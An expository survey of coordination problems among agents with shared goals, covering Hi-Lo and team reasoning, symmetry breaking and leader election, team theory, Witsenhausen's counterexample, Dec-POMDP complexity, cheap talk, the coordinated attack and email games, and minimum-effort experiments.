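Two people can understandably fail to match when their options are equally good. Failure is harder to explain when one outcome is better for both players than any other, as in the Hi-Lo game, where two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

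| | Second player: High | Second player: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that almost everyone chooses High in experiments. It is surprisingly hard to say why High is the rational choice.

Suppose the first player thinks that the second will choose High with probability *p*. Choosing High is then worth 2*p* on average and choosing Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better if *p* is more than 1/3. But the first player needs a reason to believe that *p* is that large. The second player has the same problem, so each player's reason to choose High depends on the other already having one. If both expect Low, both will choose Low, their predictions will be correct, and neither could have done better by switching alone. Even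 common knowledge that both are rational doesn't rule this out.

The players do even worse if each chooses High with probability 1/3. Their average payoff is then only 2/3, yet neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With 2/3 as the baseline, a pair that always chooses Low has a collective capability of 1/4, although its collective alignment is 1.

Making the players care more about each other would not help. Gold and Colman show this by replacing each player's payoff with a weighted average of both players' payoffs. Because the two payoffs are equal in every cell, averaging them leaves the table unchanged, even for two complete altruists.

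### Making the best outcome a rule

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a direct solution in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They added to the usual assumptions about rationality the principle that if one equilibrium is better for every player than all the others, rational players choose it. Game theorists call such an equilibrium payoff-dominant. Two players who know that both accept the principle can each expect the other to choose High.

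The payoff-dominance principle assumes what it is supposed to explain. If a player asks why the other will choose High, the only answer is that rational players choose payoff-dominant equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded the principle as a temporary workaround.

Harsanyi later abandoned the principle because of an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about a version of the stag hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but it is risky, so a hunter should try it only if the other is more than 7/8 likely to do the same.

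Aumann argued that one hunter's promise to hunt the stag would not make it any safer for the other to do so. A hunter who plans to chase hares gets 8 rather than 7 if the other hunts the stag, and so would make the same promise. This argument depends on a partial conflict of interest, so it doesn't apply to Hi-Lo. A player who intends to choose Low gains nothing by persuading the other to choose High, so a promise would be believable if the players could make one. Harsanyi could have kept the principle for games in which the players have identical preferences, but it would still not give them a reason to follow it.

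### Reasoning only a few steps

A player who has no idea what the other will do cannot escape the circle by assigning a probability of one half to each of the other's choices. With those probabilities, High is worth 1 and Low is worth 1/2, so the player chooses High. But a rational partner can follow the same argument and will also choose High with certainty, which contradicts the probability of one half that the player started from.

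Level-*k* models, which assume that people reason to a limited depth, treat this inconsistency as a fact about people. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks whatever stands out. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. In Hi-Lo, if level-0 players choose at random, everyone at level 1 or above chooses High. Gold and Colman report that level 1 is the most common level in experiments, followed by level 2.

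These models may describe how people think, but they don't show that choosing High is rational. Level-1 players assume that their partners don't reason, which is usually wrong. The prediction also depends on what level-0 players do. If Low appeared in bright red and 70% of level-0 players chose it for that reason, a level-1 player would expect 0.6 from High and 0.7 from Low, so everyone from level 1 upwards would choose Low. Gold and Colman also note that level-0 behaviour may not be consistent across games.

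Another suggestion is that people expect others to choose as they do. A player who thinks "if I choose High, my partner probably will too" expects 2 from High and 1 from Low. Most decision theorists reject this as a justification because the player's choice doesn't cause the partner's. A further suggestion is that players choose what they would have agreed on if they could have talked. Gold and Colman reply by quoting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". The players never made the agreement, so neither has a reason to expect the other to keep it.

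### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning. A team reasoner works out which combination of choices would be best for the pair and then does its own part, whereas an individual reasoner decides what to do given what the other player is likely to do. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so a team reasoner chooses High.

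This breaks the circle because it treats the pair as making the choice. The pair can choose any of the four cells in the table, and one is clearly the best, whereas an individual can choose only a row or a column, and whether that choice is good depends on the other player. If both players know that both reason this way, each can expect the other to choose High.

Team reasoning is therefore different from caring about the other player. Gold and Colman point out that sharing payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, much as pooling their money did for the two travellers. Suppose two players get $4 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both deviate, while a lone deviator gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. If they agree to split their winnings equally, the first two payoffs stay the same, but each player gets $2.50 if only one deviates. Their preferences are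 now identical, but each still does better by deviating if the other deviates, so they could be stuck at $3 each.

This doesn't happen in every prisoner's dilemma. In Gold and Colman's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. They say that sharing turns this into a Hi-Lo game, but the shared payoffs would be 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 2.5 each if only one defects, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did.

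Bacharach also considered what a team reasoner should do when the other player might not be one. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability *ω*, independently of the other, and everyone else always chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the average payoff is

2*ω*² + (1 − *ω*)²

because the players get 2 if both are team reasoners, 1 if neither is, and 0 otherwise. If team reasoners choose Low, everyone gets 1. High is better only when *ω* is more than 2/3. A group with a convention of choosing Low could therefore keep it even if half its members were team reasoners, and they would be right not to switch.

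In Sugden's more cautious theory, players reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. He now also accepts any convention that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. Both players choosing Low meets this condition, so the theory no longer singles out High.

The deepest objection to team reasoning is that it doesn't explain why anyone should ask the team's question. Any argument that doing so serves certain goals already assumes a point of view, the individual's if the goals are mine and the team's if they are ours. Bacharach thought that seeing oneself as part of a team was a psychological process rather than a choice. Gold and Colman, who defend team reasoning, doubt that instrumental rationality (choosing the best means to given ends) can ever require it, and they look to morality instead. They conclude only that choosing High is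 rational for a player who already identifies with the group. A designer who builds agents for a common purpose could make them reason this way, but each agent would still need to know that its partners did the same.

Team reasoning also requires a single best outcome. It gives the pair no answer in the matching game, where every match is equally good, or in the dropped phone call. When several plans tie for best, the team needs something other than payoffs to choose between them.

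### Options without shared names

Focal points usually depend on a shared description, such as "the lost-and-found counter" or "the only house". In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) studied players with identical preferences who play the same coordination game repeatedly and are unsure how their partners will choose between equally good equilibria. If the players have no common names for their options, they can tell the options apart only by what has happened so far in the game.

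One example is a matching game that two people play on separate screens. Both screens show the same two identical-looking discs, but each screen arranges them randomly, so "the disc on the left" may be a different disc for each player. After each round, both screens show which disc each player chose. Nothing distinguishes the players except that each knows which one is "me".

In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match half the time. If they match, they can both choose that disc again and keep matching for as long as they play. If they don't, each player now sees one disc marked "mine" and another marked "yours". These labels don't tell them where to meet, because if both stay with their own disc they miss each other again, and if both switch they swap places. The best they can do is each toss a coin to decide whether to stay or switch, which again gives them a one-half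 chance of matching. The probability that they have matched by the third round is 7/8.

Adding a third disc makes the first round harder but the rest of the game easier. The players now match in the first round only a third of the time. If they miss, exactly one disc is left that neither has chosen. Both can identify it, so they both choose it in the second round and match. Over ten rounds they average about 9.3 matches, compared with 9.0 with only two discs.

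Players sometimes even benefit from accepting a lower chance of matching now to learn more. With five discs, a miss in the first round leaves two used discs and three unused ones. If both players choose at random between the used discs, they match half the time. If they choose at random among the unused ones, they match only a third of the time, but a miss leaves one unused disc, where they are certain to meet in the next round. Trying the unused discs is therefore better unless only one round remains.

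Crawford and Haller show that optimal strategies in games like these can also form an equilibrium at every stage of play, so neither player could gain by abandoning the plan partway through. They say the players use precedents as focal points. This resembles Lewis's account, except that the players start with no shared experience and must create their first precedent by luck.

Goyal and Janssen object that rational players can have more than one optimal way to learn, and then need a convention to choose between them. In the game with two discs, players who have matched once could both stay with the same disc forever. They could equally well both switch discs every round, because they can now tell the disc they matched on from the other one. If one player stays and the other switches, they will fail to match in the next round. If both stay because that seems more natural, they are relying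 on a shared sense of what is natural as well as on the history of play. The objection doesn't apply to the game with three discs, because after a match on one disc the other two still look alike, and staying is the only way to be sure of matching again.

### When being identical is a disadvantage

Being alike usually helps two agents that need to do the same thing. Two copies of a program that see the same labelled options will always make the same choice, which becomes a problem when they need to do different things.

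Suppose two identical robots approach a wall with two doors, each wide enough for only one robot. Both robots get 1 if they take different doors and 0 if they collide. If they run the same deterministic program on the same information, they will always choose the same door and collide. Programming them to switch doors after a collision doesn't help, because both will switch and collide again.

The callers can use the fact that only one of them placed the call. The robots also need some difference between them. Serial numbers would be enough, since the robot with the lower number could always go left.

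Without such a difference, the robots can choose at random. If each goes left with probability *p*, they take different doors with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, and even then they succeed only half the time. If they keep trying, the chance that they are still colliding after ten attempts is less than one in a thousand. However, they must toss separate coins, because they will choose the same door if they both follow the same coin or generate "random" numbers from the same starting value. A shared signal can help if it sends them to different doors, just as a traffic light shows red to some drivers and green to others.

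The problem gets worse with more agents. If *n* robots choose independently and at random among *n* doors, the probability that each has a door to itself is *n*!/*n*ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two robots, about 0.09 for four, and less than 0.0004 for ten. They do much better over repeated attempts if any robot that finds a free door keeps it while the rest try again.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a more general limit in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980). She studied networks of identical processors, including rings in which each processor exchanges messages with its two neighbours. A basic task in such a network is to elect a leader, a single processor that takes charge. Angluin showed that no deterministic program can guarantee that a ring will elect a leader if its processors have no names and all run the same program.

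The simplest version of the argument assumes that all the processors work in step. They start in the same state, so they all send the same messages to their neighbours. They then all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. This repeats in every round, so if one processor ever declares itself leader, all of them do so at the same moment.

Communication solves many coordination problems but not this one, because every processor sends and receives the same messages. Greater intelligence or more computing time would not help either, as long as all the processors had the same amount. They can break the deadlock by drawing random numbers and passing them around the ring. The processor with the highest number wins, and any that tie draw again. Each processor must know how many others are in the ring so that it can tell when it has received all their numbers. Success becomes more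 likely with each draw, but no fixed number of draws guarantees it. If each processor has a unique serial number, they can choose the one with the highest.

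## Private information, unreliable messages and hard computations

Processors with unique serial numbers can elect a leader by all following the same rule. But a group with identical preferences and a way to break every tie can still do worse than it might. One member may know something that another needs, a message may get lost, or the best plan may be too hard for anyone to work out.

We can measure these losses against a single controller that sees everything the members see and directs everything they do. The controller usually does better than the members could do separately, even with the best possible rules, because each member has to act only on what it has seen itself. We call this difference the information gap. The members may do worse still because nobody has found the best rules for them to follow, and we call that further loss the computing gap.

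### What a phone call is worth

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner used the word "team" for a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. In their team theory, they studied which rule each member should follow and how much of its payoff the team should give up to let its members inform each other.

Suppose Nina and Omar run a market stall and pool the profits. On a day when the weather is fine and the supplier has stock, they make $100 if both turn up. Nina lives by the market and can see the weather, and Omar lives by the supplier and can see the stock. Each condition holds on half of all days, independently of the other. Anyone who turns up on a day when they can't trade wastes $40.

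| Calls | Best rules | Average daily profit before the cost of calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each goes if their own news is good | $5 |
| Nina calls Omar | Nina goes if it is fine; Omar goes if it is fine and there is stock | $15 |
| Each calls the other | Both go if it is fine and there is stock | $25 |

Four kinds of day are equally likely. Without calls, the pair make $100 when both pieces of news are good, lose $40 when only one is good, because one of them makes a wasted journey, and make nothing when both are bad. Their average is (100 − 40 − 40 + 0)/4, or $5 a day. No other pair of rules does better. For example, if Nina went every day, they would lose $15 a day on average. A controller who knew both facts would make $25 a day on average, so the information gap is $20, and each call closes half of it.

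A call is therefore worth up to $10, but calling can still be worthwhile at $12 a call if Nina and Omar agree that she calls only when the weather is fine. Omar can then infer from her silence that it is wet, and he calls back only if she has called and there is stock. Nina calls on half of all days and Omar on a quarter, which costs them $9 a day on average and leaves a profit of $16. The arrangement works as long as every call gets through, because a missed call looks the same as bad news.

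A team can also get stuck on bad rules, as in Hi-Lo. If Nina and Omar both stay home every day, they earn nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own rule. Control theorists call this person-by-person optimality.

### A limit or a failure?

Whether the missing $20 counts against the pair's collective capability depends on the options they have. If Nina and Omar have no phones, no pair of rules can earn them more than $5. Their collective capability is then 1 as long as each goes when the news is good, and the information gap limits what is feasible. If both have phones but never use them, they behave the same way and earn the same $5, but they could have earned more, so their collective capability is below 1.

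The formula in Sourbut and colleagues' delegation paper gives the same answer, because its benchmark is the best result that the available strategies allow. When agents have private information, a strategy is a rule linking what an agent has seen to what it does, and "call Omar" can be part of that rule only if there is a phone. The score therefore depends on which actions the modeller includes in the game.

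The members have to accept a missing channel as a limit, but it is often their principal's choice. An employer who could buy Nina and Omar phones has some responsibility for the $20, and would learn nothing about it from a score of 1. It makes sense to report the information gap separately because closing it takes a sensor or a phone line, whereas badly used phones call for a better rule.

### Messages hidden in actions

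Members with no channel can sometimes communicate through their actions. The best-known example is a problem that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes it as follows. A number is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The first controller sees the number exactly and may shift it. The second controller sees the shifted number with random noise of standard deviation 1 added, and estimates the shifted number. Both controllers want to minimise the same total penalty, which is *k*² times the square of the shift plus the square of the second controller's error.

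A single controller with both controllers' information would incur no penalty, because it could leave the number unchanged and report it exactly. The two controllers have a harder task because one has good information but is penalized for acting, while the other can act without penalty but has poor information.

Engineers would naturally try linear rules, in which each controller multiplies what it sees by a constant. These rules are optimal in many problems with bell-curve noise and squared costs. Lu and Li credit Ho and Chu with proving this for teams with "partially nested" information, meaning that if one member's action affects what another sees, the first also shares what it knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's problem doesn't meet this condition, because the second controller sees the effect of the first one's action but not the information behind it.

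Witsenhausen found a rule that does better. With σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise of size 1 almost never makes it mistake one for the other. The squared shift averages about 10.1, so the total cost is about 0.04 × 10.1, or 0.40. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives a cost of 0.96 for the best linear rules and 0.17 for a more elaborate rule that Lee, Lau and Ho found by numerical search.

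The first controller in effect uses the number itself to send a message, which takes effort. These figures also separate the two gaps. The information gap is at most 0.17, because a single fully informed controller would have zero loss. A better pair of rules reduced the loss from 0.96 to 0.17 without any new information, so a team that kept to linear rules would have a loss nearly six times as large as necessary.

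Mitter and Sahai showed that for some sequences of σ and *k*, linear rules do worse than rounding rules like Witsenhausen's by a factor that grows without limit. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, found equally large factors in versions with bounded noise and with an adversary choosing the disturbance. They also argued that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate channel between them.

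Lu and Li claim in a preprint to have found exactly when linear rules are best for Witsenhausen's problem, which he posed nearly six decades ago. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are best for every *k*. For larger σ, they are best only if *k* reaches a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. Below the threshold, no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is exactly optimal, and neither is any rule from a much wider class of well-behaved functions, although simple rules may still come very close. The claim is new and contradicts *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control*, which treats linear rules as optimal for σ = 5 and *k* = 1. Lu and Li's formula puts the threshold for σ = 5 at about 1.98. If they are right, a better rule exists at *k* = 1, but its advantage may be too small for a numerical search to detect.

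### Planning for two

In Witsenhausen's problem each controller acts once. For longer tasks, researchers use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in, one of which is the start;
- a set of actions for each agent, with the actions of all agents together fixing the probabilities of the next state and the single reward that the group receives;
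- a set of observations for each agent, which receives one privately after each step, with probabilities that depend on the actions and the new state;
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps.

A policy gives an agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. The planning problem is to decide whether some set of policies, one for each agent, has an expected total reward of at least a given number *K*. The planner has the full description of the problem and writes all the policies in advance, so the agents are separate only when they act.

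The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, an agent acting for three steps can face seven situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and two agents have 16,384 pairs. With five steps there are 31 situations, more than two billion policies for each agent, and more than four quintillion pairs.

Having many possible plans doesn't necessarily make the best one hard to find. A single agent also has a very large number of plans, but it can summarize everything it has seen as a probability for each state and plan from there. When two agents act separately, these probabilities are not enough, because the value of one agent's action also depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first agent never saw.

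Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by how much time or memory they need as their descriptions get longer. The planning problem for one agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (an online copy of a conference paper from 2000), proved that with two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Both results assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. No method can therefore solve every two-agent problem in polynomial time. Researchers strongly suspect the same of the one-agent problem, but nobody has proved it. Bernstein and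 colleagues think the worst two-agent problems probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

Their proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the task, each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile type for it. The pair lose a point if they name different types for the same square, break a rule for neighbouring squares, or name the wrong type for the top-left square, and lose nothing otherwise.

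Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both have the same legal tiling of the entire grid in mind. If black and white must alternate, this is easy, because each agent can add its row and column numbers and say "black" when the total is even. For other sets of tiles, a legal arrangement may exist but be extremely hard to find. A controller who saw both squares would only have to choose tiles for those two.

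Dividing information among the agents is enough to make planning intractable, even when their combined observations always reveal the exact state. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is still NEXP-complete then for three or more agents, but left the two-agent case open. The 2002 journal version, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, showed that the two-agent case is also NEXP-hard.

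These worst-case results concern the hardest problems that the model can describe. Nina and Omar have only four rules each, so anyone can compare the 16 pairs by hand. Many practical problems also have a structure that makes them easier, such as agents that rarely affect one another. In the worst case, even guaranteeing a plan close to the best one is very hard, but an ordinary method may still find good plans for most of the problems that people care about. The theorems concern only the computing gap. For some tasks, there is a plan that every agent would gladly follow, but no realistic amount of computing will find it. The theorems don't describe agents who get in each other's way, because the planner has already written both policies and the agents only have to follow them.

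### When talk is enough

If agents could tell each other everything they saw, instantly and without using resources, they would all have the same information, and their planning problem would reduce to that of a single agent. Because their preferences are identical, they would also have no reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues rely on this when they argue that one agent can announce its choice and the rest can follow.

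Economists call talk "cheap" when it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show how it can still convey information. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give an applicant, Sally, the one that suits her. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the company thinks the two equally likely. In the table, Sally's payoff comes first.

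| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally says nothing about her ability, the company gives her the undemanding job and gets 1.5 on average, while she gets 0.5. If she says what her ability is and the company believes her, it gets 2 and she gets 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

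The argument weakens once interests diverge. If Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, she would always claim high ability and the company would learn nothing. If she only wanted to seem slightly better than she is, she could still convey something, but only vaguely. Even a small conflict can also limit what talk about plans achieves. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk helped them avoid entering together, but could not coordinate them completely if there was any conflict between them.

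Identical preferences remove the motive for lying but don't guarantee that anyone will listen. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the company ignores whatever Sally says about her ability, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, the company is right to ignore her. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists. Saying "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low would also work, provided the company understood. Talk is itself a coordination problem, which people have usually solved in advance by learning a common language. Farrell and Rabin therefore regard babbling as absurd in a case like Sally's.

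The leader-and-followers argument depends on three further conditions. The first is that the agents have a communication channel that works when they need it. The two people in the dropped phone call could settle the matter in one sentence if they were still connected. Hammond and colleagues also mention decisions that leave no time for discussion and information too complex to pass on. They expect advanced AI systems to communicate so well that the problems worth studying will be those where delay, complexity or privacy limits communication.

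Agents also need to attach the same meaning to their messages, and a shared language may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues give the example of agents that use different interfaces to the same tools. Suppose one software agent tells another, "I'll take the first fifty files, you take the rest." If one agent's list is sorted by date and the other's by name, they will process some files twice and miss others.

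To coordinate, agents must know what they need to settle, and this is the condition they are most likely to overlook. Two drivers linked by radio might discuss their speed and route but never mention which side of the road to keep to, because neither has driven in a country with the opposite rule. Hammond and colleagues warn that the need to coordinate may not be obvious in an unfamiliar setting, and suggest fixed communication protocols where safety is at stake.

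### Two generals and a messenger

Even agents who know exactly what to say may be unsure that their message has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it will lose. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

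General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know whether A received the acknowledgement, and A would not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never attack.

Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If no messages are delivered, B has heard nothing and can't join in. Now suppose that n messages are not enough but n + 1 would be. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must also attack whether or not it arrives. So n messages were enough, which is a contradiction.

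To be certain of attacking together, the generals would need common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message gives them only one more level of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses use another puzzle to show that these levels have practical effects. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither can tell whether they are. Then he announces aloud that at least one of them is. When he next asks, both say no. Alice reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have known at once that he was the muddy one, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way about himself. Both already knew what their father announced, but now each also knows that the other knows it, which they would not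 have learned if he had whispered it to each of them in secret.

The muddy children need as many levels of knowledge as there are muddy children. No finite number is enough for the generals, because they insist on certainty. If they accepted a small risk, A could send the same order with ten messengers by separate routes. If each messenger had an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, B would fail to receive the order only once in ten billion times, and both generals could attack at dawn. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can attain, which suit tasks where the agents only need to act within some bounded time of each other.

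### The email game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that agents who weigh risks, and don't demand certainty, may still face the generals' trouble. In a version of his game with specific numbers, two players each choose to stay or go. On a quiet day both do best if both stay, and on a busy day both do best if both go. The two kinds of day are equally likely, and only the first player can see which it is. On a busy day her computer emails his, his replies automatically, hers replies to the reply, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message is lost with probability 0.1. Each player can see how many messages have reached their own computer.

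| Outcome | Rubinstein's payoffs | Identical payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose what suits the day | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both choose the opposite | 0 each | 0 each |
| One goes and the other stays | −2 for the one who goes, 0 for the other | −2 each |

Under Rubinstein's payoffs, if the second player gets no message, the chance that the day is quiet is 10/11, so he stays. Suppose the day is busy and the first player gets no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that he never heard from her is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. He stays if he hasn't heard from her, so going would give her at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58. Staying gives her 0, so she stays.

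The second player is in the same position if he has received one message but no answer to his reply. There is again a 53% chance that his reply never arrived, in which case she stays, so he stays too. The same argument applies at every later step, so the players stay even after a hundred messages, when both are certain that the day is busy and that the other knows it. Their average payoff is 0.5.

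The automatic replies make coordination harder. If the computers sent only the first email, the first player would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from going on a busy day, provided that the second player acts on the email. This is more than the 0 she would get by staying, so they could rely on a single message. With replies, she stays whenever one fails to arrive. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes another solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages are reliable enough.

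Rubinstein's players have nearly identical preferences, differing only over mismatches, but his result depends on that difference. A player who has doubts can safely stay, because any loss falls on the other player.

The last column of the table removes the difference by charging 2 to both players for any mismatch. (Rubinstein does not analyse this version, and the calculation here is new.) Let the players follow the rule "act on the first message": she goes on every busy day, and he goes if he has received at least one message. On quiet days both stay and get 1. On busy days they both go with probability 0.9, and she goes alone with probability 0.1. The average payoff is

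0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.85

compared with 0.5 if they always stay.

"Act on the first message" is an equilibrium because neither player gains by breaking the rule. If he gets no message, staying is worth (10 − 2)/11, or about 0.73, and going is worth about −1.73. If he gets a message, he knows that she is going, so he should go too. She has the most reason to stay when the day is busy and she gets no reply. Even then, going is worth −0.58 and staying is worth −0.95, because there is a 47% chance that he has the message and will go without her. She therefore goes, and the chain of doubts never starts.

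Always staying is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to stay would lose 2 by going. Players with identical preferences can still get stuck in that equilibrium, as they can on Low in Hi-Lo, but unreliable messages no longer make this unavoidable.

A fully informed controller would earn 1 in this game, and no pair of rules does better than 0.85, so the information gap is 0.15. The players can shrink the gap by making the channel more reliable. If she could send three copies of the first email, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost, he would miss all three one time in a thousand, and the average payoff would rise to 0.9985.

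Caution would be correct if the channel were worse or the penalty for a mismatch were larger. With a single email and more than one message in three lost, the rule "act on the first message" earns less than always staying. The same is true with one message in ten lost if the penalty for a mismatch exceeds 9. The generals are an extreme case, because demanding certainty amounts to treating a lone attack as infinitely bad, and then no channel that ever loses a message is good enough.

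## Experiments with people who want the same outcome

In theory, agents with identical preferences can fail to coordinate, but it takes experiments to find out how often people do. Experimenters usually pay volunteers according to what their group achieves. If every member earns the same amount as the others in every outcome, their preferences are identical as far as money goes. Several of the best-known experiments don't quite meet this condition, so it matters exactly who earned what.

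### Matching a stranger

Experiments on focal points come closest to testing people with identical preferences, because two players try to give the same answer and either both succeed or both fail. Colman (1997) reports in *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games* that people often succeed in such games by choosing whatever stands out.

Two people can give the same answer without thinking about each other. Asked to name a flower, both may say "rose" because it is the first one that comes to mind. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) therefore compared people who were trying to match a partner with people who simply picked an answer. The second group's answers show how often people match without trying.

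The people trying to match did much better. Asked to name a year, the pickers gave widely scattered answers, while most of the matchers wrote the current year, 1990. "Rose" was the most common flower in both groups, but the matchers wrote it far more often.

A change like this makes pairs match much more often. If the share of people who write "rose" increases from one third to two thirds, the chance that two people drawn at random both write it increases from 1/9 to 4/9. More than half of all pairs still don't both write "rose", so even a strong focal point can leave a lot of miscoordination.

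### When one person can hold back the group

Groups find coordination harder when a single cautious member can lower everyone's earnings. The standard test is the minimum-effort game, which comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating, and in each round a player earned

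$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60

Some of the resulting payoffs are:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Working harder than the others costs 10 cents a unit and earns nothing extra, while working less saves 10 cents a unit but loses 20. This gives seven equilibria of this kind, and all players rank them in the same order, from $1.30 each when everyone chooses 7 down to $0.70 each when everyone chooses 1.

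The minimum-effort game is close to a common-interest game, but the players' preferences are still not identical, because they disagree about outcomes that are not equilibria. If Ann chooses 1 and Ben chooses 7, she earns $0.70 and he earns $0.10. If they swap choices, they swap earnings too, so Ann prefers the first outcome and Ben prefers the second.

Groups of 14 to 16 students began with a wide spread of efforts, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort, 1. Once everyone in a group chooses 1, its collective capability is 0 by Sourbut and colleagues' definition, because no equilibrium pays less than the $0.70 that any player can guarantee by choosing 1.

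Some of the same students later played in pairs with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had already seen effort collapse in the large group. Students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend, so a small group was not enough by itself. Crawford suggests that students in fixed pairs, unlike the others, may have chosen high efforts partly to influence what their partner did next.

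A simplified version of the game shows why group size matters so much. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 only if the chance that all the others will is better than even. With one partner, the player needs to be more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, but with 15 others who choose independently, the player needs to be more than 95% sure of each.

Part of this caution comes from the remaining conflict of interest. Suppose the 16 players pooled their earnings and split them equally, which would make their preferences identical. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 would then bear only a sixteenth of the cost, so choosing 7 would be worthwhile for a player who was only about 79% sure that each of the others would do the same. (Both figures are new calculations from the payoff formula.) Everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium, but a group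 would be less likely to end up there.

The experimenters also ran a version in which effort cost nothing. All players then earned the same amount in every outcome, so this was a true common-interest game. In the first round 84% chose the highest effort, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost of effort returned, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoffs, and the large groups fell to the lowest effort only when effort had a private cost.

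However, making effort free also removes the risk of choosing 7, since a player can't lose by it whatever the others do. The free version is therefore an easy common-interest game, and we can't infer much from it about hard ones. Players would probably coordinate less successfully if a mismatch hurt everyone equally, as in the common-interest version of the email game.

### Precedent and growth

In related experiments published in 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made earnings depend on the group's median effort. A player earned more when the median was high and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. Groups of nine started with different medians, and nearly all settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium that matched their first-round median. A group that started at 4 could settle on earning $1.00 each per round, when $1.30 was available.

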